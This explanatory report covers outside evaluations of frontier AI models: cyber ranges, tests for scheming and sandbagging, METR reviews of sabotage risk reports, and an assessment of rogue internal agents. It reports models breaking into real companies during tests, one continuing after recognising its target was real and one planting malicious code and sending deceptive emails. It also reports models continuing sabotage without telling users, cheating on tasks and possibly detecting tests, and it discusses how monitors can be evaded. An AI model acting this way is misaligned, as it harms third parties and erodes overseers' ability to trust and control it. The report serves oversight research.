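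In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

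Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three completions out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, and if the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had been equally capable, a gap as large as 3 against 6 would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved. The exact rate matters less to a defender than the fact that the model can succeed at all, because an attacker with a 30 per cent chance per attempt has about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

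UK AISI concluded from the April result only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had been given access. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, and it announced that it would build harder ranges.

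UK AISI published results from one of its cyber ranges, "Zero Energy", in December 2026. The range has many of the protections of a carefully run company network, and UK AISI did not plant a route through it for the models to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A run typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI listed many reservations. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's security features, no person or AI system was responding to the attack, and the network had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended.

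These reservations make it hard to say how the two models would perform against a real company. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, because UK AISI gave all three models the same objective on the same range. But a range can't be used to compare the best models once they solve it every time, and they already did so on Zero Energy in the first results UK AISI published from it.

### Apollo's tests for scheming

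METR and UK AISI mostly test whether a model can do something. Apollo Research also tests whether the model would do it, which is harder to determine when the model can recognise that it is being tested.

Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with three earlier OpenAI models and some pre-release checkpoints. Some of the tests looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. According to OpenAI, when Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, it let the model learn that a high score might lead the developer to remove the tested ability or block the model's release, and checked whether the model then gave more wrong answers.

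According to the OpenAI system card, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. The model's accuracy did not fall when it had a reason to answer wrongly. It mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint.

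Apollo could not conclude from the lower figure that the model was less aware of being tested, because it might have been just as aware but written about it less. In one of the sandbagging tests, the model was also completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70 per cent of samples, so even when it suspected a test, it often misunderstood what was being tested.

GPT-5.5 answered correctly despite an incentive to fail, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52 per cent of the samples with the incentive, and in none without it. Its correct answers could mean that it had no inclination to sandbag, or that it recognised the incentive as bait and gave the answer it thought the tester wanted.

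Apollo Research's conclusions also changed over this period. In December 2025, it judged GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. Two months later, GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and beat the human baselines. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo's published findings compare the risk with that of earlier models. This comparison is useful only if the earlier models were safe enough. It also depends more on how a model tends to behave than a judgment about capability does, and evidence about behavior is weakened most when a model recognizes that it is being tested.

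UK AISI also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research it was assisting. According to the OpenAI system card, UK AISI found no confirmed case of sabotage when the model started the work itself. When the model was placed in the middle of work where sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage in about 1 per cent of cases, mostly without telling the user. The model showed awareness of the test in 3.2 per cent of samples in the first set-up and 9 per cent in the second. UK AISI treated the result as initial evidence. The agreement between two teams using different scenarios gives it some support, but the model sometimes showed awareness of being tested in both teams' work.

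METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that no traditional pre-release test can settle the matter, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

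### Short access and lower bounds

Most evaluators also have too little time. After testing o3 in April 2025, METR said that it had done the work in a relatively short time with only simple harnesses, and that it expected more elicitation to improve performance. Evaluators still get short testing periods, such as SecureBio's four business days with GPT-6 Astra. A short period most harms the parts of an evaluation that come last or need repeating. An evaluator can usually finish its standard runs in a week, but it may not have time to read the transcripts, discover that a tool was broken and run the tasks again.

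More computing time can also make a large difference. OpenAI cites UK AISI's finding that raising the budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and that performance was still rising at the higher figure. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call such a result a lower bound and report the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. This is good advice, and it applies equally to developers' own tests.

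A low result on a capability evaluation supports releasing the model with ordinary safeguards only if the evaluator can explain why more time, a better harness or a bigger budget would not have raised it. An evaluator that has had the model for only a few days will struggle to do that.

### Tests that broke into real companies

In 2026, some tests of AI models' cyber abilities harmed people who were not involved in the tests. Anthropic began looking for such cases in July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and searched 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs a Claude model reached the internet through one of Irregular's test environments and gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in total. The earliest incident was in April.

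Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew. In the worst case, a model obtained passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

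The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it was attacking a real system and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into these differences because the cases were not a controlled comparison. The models mistook real companies for part of a test, which is the opposite of the problem Apollo faces when its subjects realise that they are being tested.

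In a similar case, OpenAI (2026) said that Irregular had notified it on 29 July that a model had broken into a real website, which the model mistook for part of an exercise. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company. In September, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google had confirmed that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. Constantin sees the affair mainly as a failure to manage a supplier. This view is consistent with Anthropic's statement that its models used only basic techniques, but it does not explain why one of them continued after recognising that its target was real.

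Irregular told Semafor in a statement that this was not a "sandbox escape", meaning the models had not broken out of a properly sealed environment, and that no issues remained open (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. He said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day. The time it took to discover the fault is more troubling than the length of the repair, since about three months passed between the first incident and Anthropic's search.

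Irregular, a firm whose business is testing others, published the findings of its own investigation in August, and security experts criticised them in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. The company did not say how many incidents there had been. It argued that they were not really separate because they came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic had said that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that an outside reader could not check anything in the document.

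UK AISI also had an incident in July. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. According to OpenAI, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. The Record reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to real developers. UK AISI published the number and nature of the events, named the models and committed to an independent review. It told The Record that it had found no harm and had notified the people and platforms affected.

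The companies responded mostly by announcing future work. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers, and began talks with METR about an independent review. OpenAI said it would review its outside testing, including when to allow internet access, when to stop a test and whom to notify. Irregular paused the affected evaluations, added safeguards and promised a paper on safe testing. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*) that an ordinary cybersecurity company could face lawsuits and regulatory action for similar mistakes.

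Evaluators have to decide whether to connect their tests to the internet. Lahav and UK AISI have argued that controlled access may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities, according to Bloomberg. A test without internet access withholds tools that a real attacker would have. But if the connection is open, someone has to watch what the model does with it. UK AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of detecting it, but by then the evaluation had been running for three days.

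## Reviews of developers' own tests and risk reports

An outside evaluator can also review a developer's own tests, or its whole argument about a risk, instead of running the tests itself. Reviewers can then consider evidence they could not produce themselves, such as the results of expensive training experiments or the opinions of the company's own researchers.

### The review of gpt-oss

OpenAI describes three forms of outside work on its models. Independent evaluators apply their own methods, as METR and Apollo Research did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Subject-matter experts try a model on realistic tasks from their field and answer a survey about how useful it was. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of such experts versions that answer harmful requests. The experts worked through their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared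 with a novice. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI measures and interprets a risk, and recommend changes.

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked METR and other reviewers to criticise its method for estimating the model's worst-case risks. OpenAI had confirmed that the default model did not reach its indicative thresholds for High capability, the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. But the model is open-weight, so an attacker could download its weights and train it further. To test what such an attacker could achieve, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for the greatest possible ability in biology and cyber. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI asked for a review of the method because an outside team would have needed the infrastructure of a major developer to repeat the work.

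The review's scope was narrow. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it improved elicitation or added a test, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and was feasible within 14 business days with data the company could obtain. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. The reviewers read an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way. They then met the researchers to ask questions. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

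| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Requests for other information | 3 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI counted nine recommendations as incorporated and METR counted eight, perhaps because METR considered one of the urgent ones only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR why it declined the others. It accepted most of the recommendations on elicitation but only a third of those for additional tests.

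Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the company's three other biology evaluations, so ProtocolQA seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. METR asked for more checks on the test. OpenAI fixed faults in an earlier version that had overstated models' performance, then reran all the models. It also added protocols with deliberate errors to the fine-tuning data, which gave the model practice at a similar task. It published results for a version trained only to stop refusing, so readers could better distinguish refusal from inability.

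OpenAI did not clearly tell METR what result would have led it to classify gpt-oss as High. It first answered that it decides through a holistic process. When METR followed up, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR suggested that developers publish such thresholds or show them to reviewers before the evaluation begins.

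*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* reports that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI rates below High. This comparison supports OpenAI's conclusion without a published threshold, but only if OpenAI rated o3 correctly, and o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four evaluations.

### What a reviewer checks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) classes these reviews as confirmation, in which an outsider checks the developer's assessment instead of applying independent methods. The reviewer can rerun a test, examine its design, or follow the whole argument from the results to the decision, which the Forum calls a holistic review. Reviewers who rerun tests usually choose results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. They may find problems that a review of the design alone can't catch, such as a mistake in the code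 or a score that changes when someone slightly rewords the prompt.

The threat model determines which dangers a test can reveal, so a review can sensibly begin there. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with limited resources. This left out METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then releases the new weights for others to use. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider this case.

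The reviewer then asks whether the tasks measure the dangerous ability. A test about pathogens may measure only knowledge of general microbiology. Many cybersecurity tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. A model may do well at these because it is good at puzzles. The reviewer also considers difficulty, because every model passes a test that is too easy, and a test that is too hard can miss a danger that already exists.

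On elicitation, METR asked OpenAI to plot scores against the computing time the model used to answer, which would show whether scores were still rising at the longest times tested. OpenAI provided this plot for one evaluation.

Sample size is easier to check, because the reviewer can calculate what the result allows. Suppose a developer gives a model the same task 30 times and it fails every time. If the runs are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

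(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 9.5 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer would need 299 failed attacks in a row to bring this upper limit below 1 per cent.

The formula works only if the runs are independent. If all 30 fail because of the same broken tool, they provide little more evidence than one run would. The limit also applies only to the prompts, tools and computing budget that the developer used.

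Finally, the reviewer checks whether the result supports the conclusion. A developer who writes "the model cannot do this" after 30 failures has treated absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The Forum lists this fault, along with selecting favourable data and assuming that attackers will not think of simple workarounds. Although the Forum represents developers, it acknowledges that a holistic review is limited because documents describe how a safeguard is supposed to work, which may differ from how it works in practice.

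### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed a developer's complete argument about risk. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding weaknesses in code to help a future model, or copying itself out of the company and operating independently.

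Anthropic also made three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

METR began its review on 20 August 2025. It saw the unredacted report, a draft review by an Anthropic team, sample data from the company's alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. Anthropic's staff answered further questions in writing and on calls, and Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4. METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's judgement that each of the nine routes contributed little risk.

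METR's main disagreement with Anthropic concerned hidden reasoning. Anthropic thought a model with a deceptive motive would almost certainly have revealed it somewhere, since it would have to work out how to hide the motive without writing any reasoning down. METR replied that concealment might not take much reasoning, because training could have taught the model to leave certain things out by something like instinct. The model might recognise a test in the same way. METR therefore thought Anthropic was too confident in its alignment tests and monitoring, though it considered such hidden misalignment unlikely given its experience with previous models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

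METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged how hard it would be to sabotage safety research or poison training data. It pointed out that current systems might conceivably do either if a company took no precautions.

The most valuable exchange was about how much pressure training had put on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model punished during training for writing suspicious thoughts may stop writing them and still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic found the error itself, but it might not have looked if METR had accepted the first answer.

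METR's earlier draft raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published review raised three significant issues and nine minor ones. Some of the issues in the published review were new, so Anthropic resolved more of the original issues than the totals suggest.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment on its redactions. METR compared the full and public versions and found that the deletions were small, marked in the text and made for fair reasons. One deletion concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the public version now mentions that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training scale that accounts for better algorithms. Anthropic did not publish the estimate, and METR could not directly verify it.

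### A more capable model

In early 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. This time its report covered eight routes to sabotage. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had redacted and a draft of another internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with the conclusion, but it was uncertain about one supporting claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

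One reason was that METR knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. None of the known cases was very serious, but METR thought that an assessment that had missed them might have missed worse ones too. It also expected the model to recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests, and recommended that Anthropic investigate how often this happened and how it changed the model's behaviour.

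METR's other major objection was to Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities, a survey of 16 employees. METR did not think the survey would reliably catch a dangerous ability as it emerged, and believed it was still possible to design tests that would put an upper limit on what such a model could do. It also recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent coverage.

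The private correspondence did not always reassure METR. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had caught.

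METR received the report on 11 February and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had assumed dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although they could plausibly arise in other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic should have stated clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, preferably in a form that a test could refute.

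METR (2026) published reviews of both the original and the revised version, and recommends that readers use its review of the original. This is better than the pilot, in which METR published only its final review and a count of the earlier issues, because a reader who sees only the final version can't tell how good the developer's argument was before the reviewer helped improve it.

### A survey of 16 employees

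The next review centred on the same survey. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research and development. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. Its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on its staff's opinions.

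For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic showed METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up with participants, and some results of its internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent.

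METR also thought that the wording might encourage low answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and the main table's label referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that employees could answer accurately whatever the wording, because its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had taught it not to expect accurate survey answers about AI's effects on people's own work.

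Five of the 16 participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Three thought the replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five directly to clarify their answers, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But a company that questions only the answers implying high risk will correct only the mistakes that overstate risk.

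METR then learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50 per cent and one missing. Even if all 16 had answered below 50 per cent, that would have been weak evidence about the wider staff. By the same calculation as for the 30 failed runs, up to about 17 per cent of employees could have disagreed, even with a random sample.

Two of METR's objections would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic had considered only full automation, but AI could speed up research dramatically before that point, for example if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought it probably would be, but said it lacked the expertise in areas such as biology to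 investigate this deeply.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a risky field of science. In an updated review, METR removed two issues because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing survey answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the survey question. These corrections would describe the survey more accurately without making it stronger evidence.

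METR's ratings could mislead someone who reads only the summary tables. METR calls an issue critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. Since METR accepted the conclusion for other reasons, it marked nothing as critical and wrote "Agree" beside a claim for which Anthropic had not given adequate support. Some of the outside evidence is also unavailable to anyone deciding whether to release a model. METR said in March too that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

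### Biology and Anthropic's review policy

METR did not review Anthropic's chapters on chemical and biological weapons in the Risk Report. SecureBio, which is better placed to judge such material, has reviewed Anthropic's case on chemical and biological risk. SecureBio describes an arrangement in which the reviewer sees the non-public data behind the company's decision, can ask follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusion. This arrangement suits biology because much of the evidence can consist of a few experts' opinions of the model's work, which a reader can't check from a published score.

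Anthropic's policy now provides for outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic has committed to publishing a report every three to six months. Its commitment to outside review is weaker. Version 3 of the policy requires a review only in certain circumstances, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the company's promise to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review. Reviewers are supposed to know AI safety well, have an incentive to be honest and have no major conflicts of interest, and Anthropic is supposed to give them the report with few or no redactions.

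In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public purpose, to request an outside review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The approval requirement gives someone other than the company's managers a say in who does the review. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has separate provisions on choosing reviewers, on their timing and access, and on what a review should contain. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Trust had not requested a review by mid-August.

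Anthropic also changed one of the standards a reviewer would apply. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A reviewer could confirm this without judging whether Anthropic should have changed the wording. That judgment would be part of an adequacy review, which the reviewer can do only if the terms of the work allow it.

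### What the reviewer takes on trust

METR has acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith on many points in the pilot, and that its methods would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review. As one precaution, it gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of statements to confirm or deny. These included statements that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal relevant abilities, had not seen it deliberately perform badly, and had not kept from METR any way it knew of to bring out more of the model's ability. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

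METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that staff who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system and allowed METR to contact other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview could hardly confirm the whole checklist.

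The developer can also influence what the public learns. For both of its 2026 reviews, METR accepted that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review was published. METR wants to limit the developer's control over publication to redactions in future. It reports that Anthropic did not use the process to change METR's conclusions, and that the only change in either review was to make the description of one minor issue less revealing.

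OpenAI's one material edit to METR's gpt-oss review removed a reference to differences between a draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. METR had mentioned these differences when discussing how OpenAI responded to METR's request for clear criteria. OpenAI had the reference removed because it considers its drafts confidential. As a result, readers can't see how OpenAI's account of the criteria changed during the review.

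Under these conditions, a reviewer's criticism is usually stronger evidence than its approval. METR's finding that the survey could not support Anthropic's conclusion holds whatever else Anthropic may have left out, because it concerns the argument Anthropic published. When METR approves an argument, it can say only that the conclusion follows if the facts it saw were accurate and nothing important was missing. It can be more confident when it has its own measurements to compare, as it did with Opus 4.6.

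A reviewer can also point out a danger that the developer left out, as METR did with partly automated research. But the reviewer may lack the evidence to judge how large that danger is, because the developer gathered its evidence to answer a different question. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents inside four companies.

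## Assessments of whole companies and of incidents

Testing a model before its release reveals little about the risk from AI agents that a developer uses for its own programming and research. A company may use a model internally for months before customers see it. The risk also depends on what the agents can access inside the company and who monitors them, so an evaluator has to assess the company as well as the model. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans for regular assessments of the risk of losing control of AI at each partner company. METR would use these to judge whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk. The *Frontier Risk Report* was its first attempt. Less than two months after METR published it, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, and three outside researchers investigated how the agents had behaved.

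### Means, motive and opportunity

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, the company's internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

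METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to stop one. It grouped its evidence under means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

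To assess agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It also drew on the companies' accounts of how they used agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. An agent would need those abilities to keep an unauthorised operation going once people were looking for it.

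The evidence on motive came mainly from real incidents. METR documented 44 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These came from system cards and other public documents, private disclosures by the companies, and METR's own tests, where agents had cheated. METR rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its instructions and how much it had done to hide this. It gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, which is sensible when models can recognise a test. But the incidents are not a representative sample, because they include only what somebody noticed, and companies that monitor their agents more closely will have more to report.

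METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models had to reason in written language to do hard tasks, so a company that monitors this reasoning will probably notice a harmful plan. The evidence included technical results, such as the models' performance on four benchmarks when they could not reason first, and the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR could not easily check these statements, and during its 2025 pilot with METR, Anthropic had needed to correct its first answer to a similar question about training. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality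 but had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour. The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company defeated parts of it with modest effort, but METR thought current models would find this very hard.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both limits apply only if the company already suspects something. METR also expected possible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

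### What the companies could keep out

METR claims that the exercise gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than its earlier work with developers. The claim about independence is fair in one important respect, because none of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. By contrast, Anthropic kept its veto over a later METR review of one of its risk reports, as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed in October.

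The companies had other ways to influence the result, which METR described in a footnote. Any participant could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Participants could redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Unmentioned redactions removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the core assessment, and it avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. It said that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that this affected how it designed the exercise and which redactions it contested.

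The option to leave silently is the most serious of these weaknesses. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn, and the public would never have known that it had taken part. Even if no company threatened to leave, METR had a reason to keep them all content until they had given their approvals. METR's freedom to publish the final text without approval is therefore worth less than it appears, because the companies could still withhold the facts it would contain.

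These weaknesses all tend to make the companies look better, so they give little reason to doubt METR's finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. They matter more for the reassuring finding that such a deployment would not be robust, which depends more on what the companies chose to show METR about their monitoring. The public report is also of limited use to a regulator or customer interested in one company. METR asked four developers the same questions and knows how their answers differed, but it deliberately gave readers few ways to compare them.

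Evaluators with better access may still be unable to publish much of their evidence. METR had much deeper access to a single company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

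### Six days at OpenAI

In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the July breach the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own. Anthropic's earlier cases became known only afterwards. OpenAI had been running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified software vulnerability to break into a target program. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, counted about 17,600 automated actions against its systems over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

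OpenAI agreed on 29 July to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The investigators had seven questions to answer, about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one, and the other six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations the day before.

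OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it gave the investigators free use of its models, a benefit they valued at roughly $400,000. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They had planned to spend two days on the premises but spent six, over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back to address gaps they had pointed out.

The most important gap was in how OpenAI had selected the transcripts. It first provided about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how the attackers behaved but not how many agents stayed out of the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board where the attack was organised. The investigators also had a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript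 of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. METR had no comparable way to check whether what Anthropic told it in the sabotage reviews was complete.

### What the agents did

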